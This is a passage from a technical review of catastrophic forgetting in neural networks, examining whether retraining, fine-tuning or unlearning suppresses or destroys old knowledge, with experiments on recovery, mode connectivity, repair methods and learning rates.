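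As a control, Yang and colleagues kept the first article first but shuffled the others every round. In this condition, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model saw it again. The model trained on the same articles equally often in both conditions, so general practice with news articles cannot explain the recovery. The fixed order must have mattered, although the model never saw two articles together and their contents were unrelated.

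The recovery was much stronger in models with 410 million weights than in those with 160 million, and it kept growing with model size. Training a model from random weights weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect also occurred in image networks and in sequences of up to 200 articles.

Yang and colleagues' evidence suggests that "anticipatory recovery", despite the name they gave it, has a simpler cause than the model predicting what comes next. Training on an article improved the model's performance on the article before it nearly as much as on the one after it, so neighbouring articles had become linked in both directions. Plotted in three dimensions, the last layer's weights followed a helix during training, completing one turn in every round. As the model came closer to training on an article again, the weights moved back towards where they had been when it last trained on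 that article.

Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model with slow weights P and fast weights w. In its simplest version, each article i is a point x_i, and the loss is

½ ‖P x_i − w‖²

After training on article i, the fast weights w equal P x_i. When article i + 1 arrives, the slow weights first take a small step that moves P x_(i+1) towards w, which is still at article i's position. The fast weights then jump to the new P x_(i+1). Each article's representation therefore moves towards the previous article's, and after many rounds the representations form a ring. As w moves around the ring, it approaches the first article's position before that article returns.

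The experiments show that training on other material can restore access to an article. Because every article is retaught once per round, they cannot show how long the learning would last without reteaching. The small model also does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

### Facts that disappear and return

Palit and colleagues removed the repetition altogether. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, until it could recall every fact. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute in half, using one half for group A and the other for group B. They then trained the model on 500 new people without replaying any of the old facts.

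When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 53% within 30 steps. Recall of A then returned to 93% while the model kept training on the same new people, and later declined to 75%. These figures are for a standard transformer. In a simpler version without feedforward layers, recall of A fell to 12%.

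A model that had never learned A would have had almost no chance of giving the right answers, because each half contained more than 60 possible answers and the new biographies contained no information about the people in A. At least 93% of the facts must therefore have survived the collapse.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues analysed their minimal model of factual memory, a small network that links keys to values. A key stands for a question about a person, and its value is the answer. Each key combines a part that all keys share with a part of its own:

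k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

The shared part, μ, represents the similar wording of questions about, for example, employers. The individual part, e_i, is a random direction that identifies the person. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a first set of weights to get a hidden state h_i, normalizes it to a fixed length, and passes it to a readout.

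A gradient step on a new fact b changes the hidden state of an old fact a in proportion to the overlap of their keys. The individual parts are nearly at right angles, so the overlap of any two keys is close to α. All the old states therefore move in almost the same way:

rate of change of h_a ≈ −α · (average error of the new facts)

The error here is the gradient of the loss with respect to a new fact's hidden state. At first, the network spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves of the answers, but the right answers all lie in B's half. The errors therefore have a shared component, which remains after averaging and shifts every hidden state, old and new, towards B's half. If the new answers come from both halves, this shift largely cancels.

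This shift suppresses the old facts without overwriting them. At its lowest point, the small network recalled only 17% of the facts in A. Removing the part of the first layer's weight change that acts on μ raised recall to 100%.

### Why normalization brings them back

After the shift, each hidden state has a shared part of length s and an individual part of length σ. Normalization keeps the total length fixed, so a larger shared part shrinks the individual part. The individual part's length as a fraction of the total is σ / √(s² + σ²), which falls from 1 when s is zero to 0.71 when the two parts are equal.

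Early in training, this helps with the new facts. Their individual parts still point to wrong answers, so shrinking those parts reduces the loss, and the shift grows. As the network learns the new people one by one, the individual parts begin to point to the right answers. The large shared part then increases the loss, so gradient descent reduces it. Because the old keys contain the same μ, the shift also shrinks for the old facts, and many of them become readable again.

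With some simplifications, Palit and colleagues derive an equation for the shift:

rate of change of s = α√d · σ(σ·γ_shared − s·γ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of hidden units. γ_shared measures how much more closely the shared direction matches the correct new answers than it matches the network's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the individual parts. γ_shared is positive at the start and quickly falls close to zero. γ_individual is negative while the individual parts are wrong and becomes positive once they are right, which turns growth into decline. A version of the equation without most of the simplifications matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

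The reversal takes time because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each one. A shared error affects every hidden state with weight α, while a single fact's error affects its own state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the small network, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared error had 64 times the weight.

Changing any of the ingredients breaks the pattern:

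| Change | What happens to recall of A |
|---|---|
| None | It collapses, partly recovers and then erodes |
| Keys have less in common | The collapse weakens into gradual forgetting |
| New answers come from both halves | Only gradual forgetting remains |
| No normalization, or ReLU units in its place | It collapses and does not recover |

Recovered accuracy in the small network stopped rising at about 56%. The force that removes the shift disappears once the network has learned the new facts, so some of the shift remains. The readout also learns to favour the new answers, and nothing reverses this. Freezing the readout raised recovered accuracy to 61%. The individual hidden states also drift separately, and nothing in the model pulls them back.

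Preventing the collapse does not prevent this last kind of damage. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of every update during training, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was no better than with ordinary training (45% compared with 51%). Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts also helped much less by the end of training. At the lowest point, it raised recall of the facts that were never replayed from 17% to 50%, much like the recovery of unpractised pairs in Hinton and Plaut's network. By the end, it raised recall of those facts only from 54% to 62%.

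The results in transformers largely matched the predictions from the small network. In the standard version, subtracting the average change in the output scores of the facts in A raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. In the simpler version, the low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The timing of recovery therefore depended on the share of new facts learned rather than the number of steps. When there were fewer new facts, recovery began after the model had learned a larger share of them. The theory does not explain why higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

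### The same collapse in a pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real facts, of which the model recalled 87%, and fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new facts. One kind gave invented people randomly chosen employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages. The other named the manufacturers of real but little-known products. No new answer began with the same word or word fragment as a tracked old answer.

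Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, because training on factual statements made the model more likely to give an answer than to continue the text in some other way. Recall then fell with both kinds of new facts. It recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but when they were about real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned all of them.

The small network suggests a reason. An invented name gives no information about the person's employer, so once the model favours the right group of answers, the shared direction cannot help it choose among them. A product's type, however, is some evidence of its manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful and there is no reason for training to remove it. If this is correct, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep the old ones hidden.

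To test whether a common shift was responsible, Palit and colleagues calculated the change fine-tuning had made to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's main layers. They then subtracted the top singular direction from each change, which is the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of it. This removed about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the removal | New facts recalled | New facts after the removal |
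|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The procedure used no old examples, so most of the facts the model no longer recalled must still have been in its weights. This was true even with the real products, where further training never brought the facts back.

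The removal also damaged the new facts, so it may simply have returned the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing edited and ordinarily fine-tuned models that recalled the same share of new facts. With the real products, the edited model at step 400 recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. When ordinary fine-tuning first reached 66% on the new facts, the model recalled only 72% of the old ones. At an earlier stage, when each model recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one recalled 73%.

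Palit and colleagues describe their small network as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, although the collapse itself may be more common. They tested only one pretrained model. The invented people and the real products differed in other ways besides how well a name predicts its answer, so the explanation for why only one set of old facts recovered is tentative.

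## Do the old and new solutions lie close together in weight space, and what would that show?

Researchers can also look at where retraining moves the weights. A network's weights together define one point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. If a retrained network ends up near its old point, its old learning may seem likely to have survived.

### The line between two networks

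For two networks of the same design, with weights w_A and w_B, the points on the straight line between them are

w(α) = (1 − α) w_A + α w_B

where α runs from 0 to 1. At each of several points, researchers build a network with the mixed weights and measure its error without training it further. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends:

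barrier = max E(w(α)) − ½ (E(w_A) + E(w_B))

They count two networks as connected if the barrier is below 2%. Other studies use the loss instead of the error.

A barrier between two networks does not show that they have learned different things, because networks that behave identically can also have a barrier between them. In the small network with output uvx, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of x. The point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the output is always 0. If the correct output for x = 1 is 1, half the squared error is 0 at both ends of the line and 0.5 in the middle. Larger networks have far more sets of weights that give the same output, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change it.

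Starting both networks from the same weights makes such mismatches less likely, but Frankle and colleagues found that a shared random start is usually not enough. They copied a network and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, the error at weights between those of the two trained copies generally rose to the level of guessing, except in a small network for handwritten digits. When they trained the network for a while before copying it, this rise in error disappeared. ResNet-20, a small image network, needed 3% of its full training before copying, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%.

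Retraining starts well past this early stage, so two networks retrained from the same trained weights are likely to be connected, regardless of what old learning they retain.

### A solution to both tasks was nearby

In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues used these lines to study forgetting. They trained a network on task 1 to get the weights w₁. They then trained one copy on task 2 alone, which gave w_seq, and another on both tasks together, which gave w_joint. Joint training normally starts from random weights, but they started both copies from w₁ so that the copies differed only in whether training continued to include task 1.

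They measured the loss on new examples along the lines between these points:

| Line | Loss measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ to w_joint | Task 1 | Stays low |
| w_seq to w_joint | Task 2 | Stays low |
| w₁ to w_seq | Task 1 | Rises |

The results were similar for handwritten digits rotated by another 22.5 degrees for each new task, and for CIFAR-100 photographs divided into tasks of five classes. The results also held as the number of tasks grew to five.

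A network that had forgotten task 1 therefore had a solution to both tasks close by in weight space. Training on task 2 alone missed it because the loss did not favour it over other solutions to task 2.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this into a training method that searches for weights connected to both the earlier solution and the new one by straight lines along which the loss stays low. It estimates the loss on earlier tasks from one stored image per class per task. After 20 tasks of rotated digits, average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary retraining and 89.8% for training on all tasks together.

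The nearby solution depends on the tasks having something in common. When task 1 was digits and task 2 was pictures of clothing, adding noise to the clothing images or randomizing their labels gradually disconnected w_joint from w_seq. Leaving some digit classes out of the joint training also broke the connections. For the photographs, a barrier appeared when joint training started from different random weights. This test doesn't apply to extinction, where the same input gets a contradictory new answer, because no solution to both tasks exists.

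### Why distance is a poor guide to forgetting

One might expect a network to forget less if its weights move less. Near w₁, the gradient of the task 1 loss is close to zero, so the change in that loss depends mainly on its curvature:

L₁(w) − L₁(w₁) ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the change in the weights, w − w₁. H is the Hessian of the task 1 loss, and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The right-hand side grows with the distance moved, but it is only an upper limit, so a long move in a flat direction can leave the task 1 loss unchanged.

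In the two-weight linear model used earlier, for example, retraining on x2 alone moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), whereas training on both x1 and x2 moves them to (1, −0.75).

| Training after x1 | Distance moved | Rise in loss on x1 | Upper limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 alone | 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.18 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.28 |

Joint training moves the weights further but causes no forgetting, because the loss on x1 is completely flat in the direction of the move. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that, after five tasks, their sequentially trained network was closer to w₁ than the jointly trained one but performed much worse on task 1.

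To see whether curvature explained the difference, they estimated the 50 directions in which the task 1 loss curved most sharply for the rotated digits. The move from w₁ to w_seq was mostly along these directions, while the move to w_joint was nearly at right angles to all of them. This fits the second-order formula.

But when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for 20 epochs per task instead of five, both moves were nearly at right angles to the steep directions, and the sequentially trained network still forgot. The loss must therefore have curved upwards further along the line, where the curvature at w₁ no longer describes it. Moving in a direction that is flat at w₁ is not enough to prevent forgetting. They conclude that joint training also keeps the weights in a region where the second-order formula remains accurate.

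### What a saved copy contributes

These experiments show that forgetting was avoidable, but not that the retrained weights still contain the old task. Moving along the line from w_seq back to w₁ requires a saved copy of w₁, which contains the old task on its own.

In the linear model, the output for x1 rises smoothly from 0.64 to 1 as the retrained weights (0.64, −0.48) move back to (1, 0). The never-trained control passes this test equally well, although it has no old learning to recover. Its output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its weights move from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

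Deep networks can fail this test, since a barrier would usually separate w₁ from a control with a different random start. Passing therefore indicates that the two networks have a common origin. However, a control with the same origin could pass without ever having learned the old material. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), cited by Mirzadeh and colleagues, found no barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

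Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the line test to a language model that learned a series of tasks, including medical, legal and financial ones, in *Analyzing and Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Parameter Efficient Tuning*. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. After each task, they mixed the new matrices with those from before the task. Some mixtures did better on the earlier tasks than the older matrices did, and some had a better average over all tasks than either set of matrices alone.

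The new weights thus contributed something useful to the old tasks, which could have been surviving knowledge or a skill learned from the new task. Ren and colleagues built a method on this result that keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the added matrices, along with some old examples. The method prevents forgetting partly by storing information about the old tasks outside the weights that are learning the new one.

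### Repair methods and the original weights

Several recent methods restore abilities that a language model lost during fine-tuning. Whether their success is evidence of suppression depends on where the restored information comes from.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a model by filtering the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix:

Δ = W_finetuned − W_original

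W_repaired = W_original + filtered Δ

The filter splits Δ into patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. It keeps the large patterns, which Abro and Tahir attribute to the new task, and discards the small ones as training noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each and tested each fine-tuned model on nine other benchmarks. In 30 of the 126 combinations, the score fell by at least three percentage points. In the worst case, fine-tuning on medical questions reduced a model's score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. On average, the filter recovered 80.9% of the lost performance while keeping 97.3% of the score on the new task. Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3% and kept 97.5%, but it lost more of the incidental improvements from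 fine-tuning on other benchmarks.

The filter is useful, and its success shows that the damage and the new skill are partly separable, but not that the fine-tuned model retained the lost abilities. The repair starts from the original weights and adds back part of the change made by fine-tuning. If the filter discarded every pattern in that change, the repair would return the original model exactly, even if fine-tuning had destroyed every ability the model had.

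Palit and colleagues removed one direction of the update, and they also needed the original weights to calculate the change. The objection is weaker in their case because they left most of the change in place. They also removed the largest pattern, whereas Abro and Tahir keep the largest ones, so forgetting may involve more than one kind of damage.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone. They attach a small side network that reads the model's hidden activity and adds a correction just before the readout:

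h_repaired = h + λ(x) · correction

The number λ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 for general questions and towards 0 for questions from the fine-tuning domain. A second network generates the side network's weights from a "fingerprint", the difference in hidden activity between the fine-tuned model and the original, averaged over 150 general prompts.

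HyperRepair therefore needs the original model, but the original model contributes little to the repair. When Tang and colleagues gave every model the same side network without using fingerprints, the average general score fell by only 2.24 points. With fingerprints, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in the domains they were tuned for.

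A larger concern is that the repair adds new information. Tang and colleagues trained the side networks on general questions with correct answers, and some repaired models did better than the original. One model scored 51.4 on a general benchmark originally, 53.8 after fine-tuning on legal contracts, and 65.4 after the repair, so the repair must have done more than restore lost performance.

Still, the side network has only about 10 million weights, 0.13% as many as the model it repairs. That model's mathematics score had fallen from 39.3 to 3.6, and the side network brought it back to 39.4. Such a small network is unlikely to have learned all of this from its training examples, so it probably relied on ability that remained in the fine-tuned model. Attaching it to a model that never had the ability would test this.

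Much of the old learning may well have survived, since Tang and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Removing those matrices restores the original model exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning, which Abro and Tahir used, changes the weights directly, so it doesn't guarantee that the original model can be recovered.

### Forgotten images that return without the old weights

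A stronger test starts from the retrained weights and uses neither the saved copy nor the forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this test on image networks in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained a ResNet on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, applied different unlearning methods to make it forget 500 of them, and then trained it for ten epochs on only the other 49,500.

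The control was a network trained from scratch without the 500 photographs. An image network can classify most photographs correctly without having seen them. When the forgotten photographs were typical of their class, the control got nearly all of them right, so the test was uninformative. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose atypical airplanes, which a network is unlikely to recognize unless it has trained on them.

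The control classified slightly under 50% of these airplanes correctly, and ten more epochs of training on the other photographs hardly changed that. Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy to about the same level, but the same further training then raised it to nearly 100%. Because this training hardly changed the control's accuracy, the photographs could not have supplied the missing information, which must have remained in the unlearned networks' weights.

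This result meets the definition of suppression used here. It resembles Hinton and Plaut's finding that retraining on some old items restores others, because the network had also already learned the 49,500 photographs. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used new photographs instead.

The size of the effect varies. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, an unlearning method called SCRUB left accuracy on the forgotten images at 85.7%, compared with 67.5% for the control. Further training raised it to 93.4%, while the control's accuracy fell to 63.5%. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the control stayed close to 50% here too, but their table does not support this. After SCRUB, the network had forgotten these images much less thoroughly than the airplanes, so there was less to recover. Each experiment was also run only once.

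One of their unlearning methods is close to ordinary retraining. It continues training the network with weight decay on only the photographs to be kept, and never trains it to get the forgotten ones wrong. The recovery phase used those same kept photographs without weight decay.

| Epochs of unlearning | Forgotten airplanes correct | Correct after ten more epochs without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
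| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% |

After 50 epochs, the network was only about ten points above the control, yet it recovered more than half of its lost accuracy once weight decay stopped. After 100 epochs, it scored below the control but still recovered to well above it.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a common privacy test, which uses a network's loss on an image to predict whether the network trained on it. On the network treated with SCRUB, the test was right 51.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. It therefore failed to detect information that further training easily brought back.

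### Distance and recovery

Siddiqui and colleagues then compared each unlearned network with the original. Networks that had moved only a short distance, such as those treated with SCRUB, generally recovered the most. There was no barrier on the straight line between the SCRUB network and the original, but there was one between the original and the control, even though those two had started from the same random weights. That agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding about copies made before training. Some of the unlearning methods that resisted recovery better also produced a barrier.

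Distance was a more reliable predictor than barrier height of whether the forgetting would last. One method was designed to create a high barrier without moving the weights far, and accuracy on the forgotten airplanes still recovered. Methods that moved the weights further resisted recovery better. The simplest added random noise to every weight and then retrained the network on the remaining photographs. After one epoch, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was 43.5%, and the recovery phase raised it only to 61.1%.

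This seems to conflict with the finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues that distance does not predict forgetting. But they measured how well a network still performed on the old task, while Siddiqui and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance the network could regain. Both results can be true if a short move in weight space is enough to disrupt the network's output but not to destroy the learning behind it.

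However, distance doesn't directly measure how much old learning remains. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the small network are far apart but compute the same function. The methods that resisted recovery best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so a large distance may simply indicate more general damage. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied the same settings to a larger network, the method that explicitly maximizes distance no longer prevented recovery.

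Measuring the distance or the barrier requires the original weights, but the recovery was done without them, so the saved-copy objection doesn't affect the evidence that what the network had learned about airplanes survived.

### Connected networks can hold different information

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, examined paths between unlearned models, mostly language models. They counted two models as connected if the loss along the path stayed low on the material to keep and high on the material to forget. Many models produced from the same original by the same unlearning method, but with different random seeds, were connected.

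Of the methods tested, only NPO produced an unlearned model with such a straight-line connection to a model retrained without the forgotten material. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most unlearning methods work differently inside the model from retraining. That may be right, but the missing connection does not prove that the forgotten material survived, because even networks that compute identical functions can have a barrier between them.

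Cheng and Amiri also tested models along the line in weight space from the original model to the unlearned one. Word-for-word recall of the forgotten text dropped first and knowledge of its content dropped later, which they describe as suppressing first and unlearning later. But these models are mixtures of the original and unlearned weights, not stages the model passed through in training. A small part of the weight change is therefore enough to stop recitation but not to remove knowledge, though the result doesn't show which happened first during training.

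Along one path between two unlearned models, scores for both forgotten and retained knowledge hardly changed. But another score, for whether an outsider could tell that a model had trained on the forgotten text, varied across nearly its entire range of −100 to +100, where zero is best. Models along a path with steady knowledge scores can therefore differ greatly in how much an outsider could learn about their earlier training.

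## How long does suppressed learning survive, and what finally destroys it?

Most recovery experiments find that old learning is still present, but they check at only one point in retraining. Luo and colleagues retrained small language models for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as the original training, and measured separately what the models produced and what they could still interpret.

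### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The training data came from an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. In the main experiment, it had 24 symbols and four levels. To make a sequence, a program picks one symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with another pair, and continues until there are 16 symbols. The model receives only these 16. At every level, each symbol has six pairs that can replace it, assigned at random when the grammar is created. No pair can replace more than one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the 16 symbols to recover every earlier symbol.

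Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They then deleted three of the six pairs that could replace each symbol at each level, and continued training on sequences generated with the remaining pairs. Generating a sequence takes 15 replacements, so only one in 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) of the original sequences was still possible.

To measure generation, they let the model write sequences, reconstructed the tree behind each one, and calculated the share of replacements that used a deleted rule. That share was one half before the retraining.

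To measure representation, the researchers took a sequence made from kept rules, replaced one pair with a deleted pair that stood for the same symbol, and compared the model's hidden activity on the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the model treats the two pairs as equivalent. As a check, they trained a linear probe to identify symbols from kept pairs and tested it on deleted ones. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both the same way.

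The third measure was how well the model could use deleted rules as context. The earlier part of a sequence used deleted rules, but the last symbol followed from kept ones. To predict that symbol well, the model had to interpret deleted rules without producing any.

The grammar assigns pairs to symbols at random, so a model that had never seen a deleted pair would have no information about which symbol the pair stood for. Success on the last two measures is therefore evidence of the original learning, even without a never-trained control.

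### Fast suppression and slow loss

The model soon stopped producing deleted rules, first at the lowest level and last at the top. For a long time afterwards, replacing a kept pair with a deleted one barely changed the model's hidden activity, and the model still predicted the last symbol almost as well as possible after a context full of deleted rules. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more steps. They declined at about the same time at every level, although the model had originally learned the levels one after another.

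Prompting the model with deleted rules did not bring them back. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, it generated a second half that fitted the first but used almost only kept rules. Much later in retraining, deleted rules became more common at the top of the tree, where the two halves join, but the model had not recovered them. It could no longer identify what the first half stood for, so its second half matched only by chance, and some of those matches used deleted rules.

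### A steady push and a random walk

Luo and colleagues attribute the two timescales to two ways in which training moves the weights. Adam, the optimizer they used, rescales every step so that its size is roughly the learning rate η, however large the gradient. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the steps add up. If the direction varies randomly from batch to batch, most of the steps cancel. After t steps, the distance moved is about

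steady push: η · t

random noise: η · √t

Moving a distance d therefore takes d/η steps under a steady push and (d/η)² steps under noise. Suppose that stopping the old output and spoiling the old representation each require moving the relevant weights by 0.01. The two distances may differ in a real network, but treating them as equal keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Learning rate | Steps until suppression (steady push) | Steps until the representation is lost (noise) |
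|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the learning rate is ten times lower, suppression takes 10 times as many steps and the loss of the representation takes 100 times as many. The stage in between, when the old learning is hidden but not yet lost, therefore lasts longer, both in steps and relative to the time suppression takes.

Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. When they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, the three curves for generation coincided. To make the curves for representation coincide, they had to multiply the number of steps by the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the distance from the original weights also grew with the square root of the number of steps, as it would in a random walk.

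The modified-loss test described earlier supports the same explanation. The modified loss removed the average gradient against already suppressed symbols, but the representations of the deleted rules still deteriorated on the same timescale.

### Holding the weights in place

If drift destroys the hidden learning, keeping the weights near their old values should preserve it. Luo and colleagues tested this by pulling the weights slightly toward their original values at every step. A strong enough pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, and a weaker one delayed the decline. In both cases the model stopped producing deleted rules just as quickly as it had without the pull, so suppression required only a small change in the weights. The pull requires a saved copy of the old weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't use, so this result identifies the cause of the loss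 but does not show what ordinary retraining preserves.

Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero and away from their old values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. Weight decay made the representations disappear earlier when this time was shorter than noise alone would have needed, but made little difference when it was longer. Noise was enough here without weight decay, whereas in the theorem about image networks, only weight decay acted on the old signal.

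### How relearning changes with time

Luo and colleagues also took copies of the model at different points in the retraining and trained each copy on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the replacements, close to the original 50%. Later copies took longer, and this slowdown began while the probe could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly. Retraining had kept making those rules less probable, and relearning had to reverse that first. Slower relearning therefore doesn't by itself show that the representation has decayed.

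Copies from the hidden stage relearned the upper three levels much faster than a fresh model with random weights learned them. Copies from the end of the retraining kept this advantage only at the top level and relearned the other three levels more slowly than the fresh model. Copies from every point were slower on the lowest level, because a fresh model learns it in very few steps. These results come from a single run, and the fresh model is a weak control because it also lacks the kept rules.

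### Two languages, and code

In a second experiment with a better control, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then continued training it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. To test whether it could still process French, they compared its hidden activity for real French sentences and for the same sentences with their words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two became much more alike, which suggests the model was losing its ability to process how French words fit together. At around the same time, French context stopped helping it predict the English sentence that followed.

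A copy from step 100 of the retraining regained its French almost immediately when it was trained on both languages again. Copies from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training to regain French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it. By this measure, retraining had at first suppressed the French and then overwritten most of it. The English-only model learned French faster than a model starting from random weights, so using the random model as the control would have made more of the French seem to survive.

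Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept French and dropped English, and when they used Turkish, whose syntax is very different from English. But the hidden stage was much shorter than in the grammar experiment, and other models keep an old language for longer. After learning French, the speech models of Plantinga and colleagues still relearned German faster than their controls did.

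There is less evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files converted to a single style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation between the two timescales only in limited cases.

In all these experiments, the new data were a narrower selection of the old, and they never contradicted an old answer or gave the model a new use for the old features. New data that do either can damage hidden learning through a steady gradient rather than noise, as in the slow erosion of individual facts that Palit and colleagues found. Luo and colleagues did try replacing all the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones. The model's predictions got worse and then improved as it learned the new rules, but the tests used only the new grammar, so they could not measure how much of the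 old one survived.

### Drift in a model that still uses what it learned

Drift does not necessarily destroy learning that the training data still support. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, examined OpenCoder-1.5B at many points in its original training on two trillion tokens (words or word fragments). For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly. These groups kept changing until the end of training. Only 14% of the neurons identified after 84 billion tokens were still in the final groups, and removing the old groups did not clearly do more harm than removing random neurons.

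Meanwhile, the model's predictions hardly changed at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token, and linear probes could still identify the elements with more than 99% accuracy. This is probably because the training data still contained Python, so training could correct any damage as it occurred. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, nothing corrected the damage to the deleted rules.

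The weights also drifted less than a random walk would predict. Wilam measured weights from a single layer, and over 1,000 steps they moved 51–67% as far as they would have if every step had been independent. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the figure fell from 65% early in training to 30% late in training, so the steps increasingly cancelled out. If fine-tuning limits drift in the same way, hidden learning in larger models could last longer than the square-root rule implies. But the drift may be limited only because the network is still training on the original data.

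### Learning rate

The two scaling rules imply that a lower learning rate protects hidden learning even if training continues until the old behaviour is equally suppressed. Suppression takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. In that time, noise moves the weights by a distance proportional to η · √(1/η), which equals √η. At a tenth of the learning rate, noise has therefore moved the weights only about a third as far by the time the old behaviour stops.

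Studies of ordinary fine-tuning also find less forgetting at lower learning rates, though most measure only scores on old tasks. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then on Spanish until every model reached the same loss on Spanish. Models trained at lower learning rates forgot less English but needed proportionally more steps. Below a certain rate, further reductions made training longer without reducing forgetting.

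In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of four models with about a billion weights each. At the same fine-tuning loss, a higher learning rate led to lower scores on six general tests and rotated the hidden activity further from its original directions. Most of the difference in rotation arose early in fine-tuning, so slow accumulation of noise cannot be the main cause. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the rotation but less than doubled the improvement in the loss, so larger steps disturbed the model more for the same progress. Rofin and colleagues describe this as partial overwriting of the old representations, but probes of image networks have shown that a rotation can leave information intact.

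A low learning rate can also leave the new material half learned. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the forgetting in a single step has an upper limit that grows roughly with the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. So the researchers divide the learning rate by that square root, which makes the steps small at the start, when the loss is high. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, after it learned facts about invented authors.

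| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Pull toward the old weights | 83.5% | −5.4 |
| Learning rate adjusted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 |

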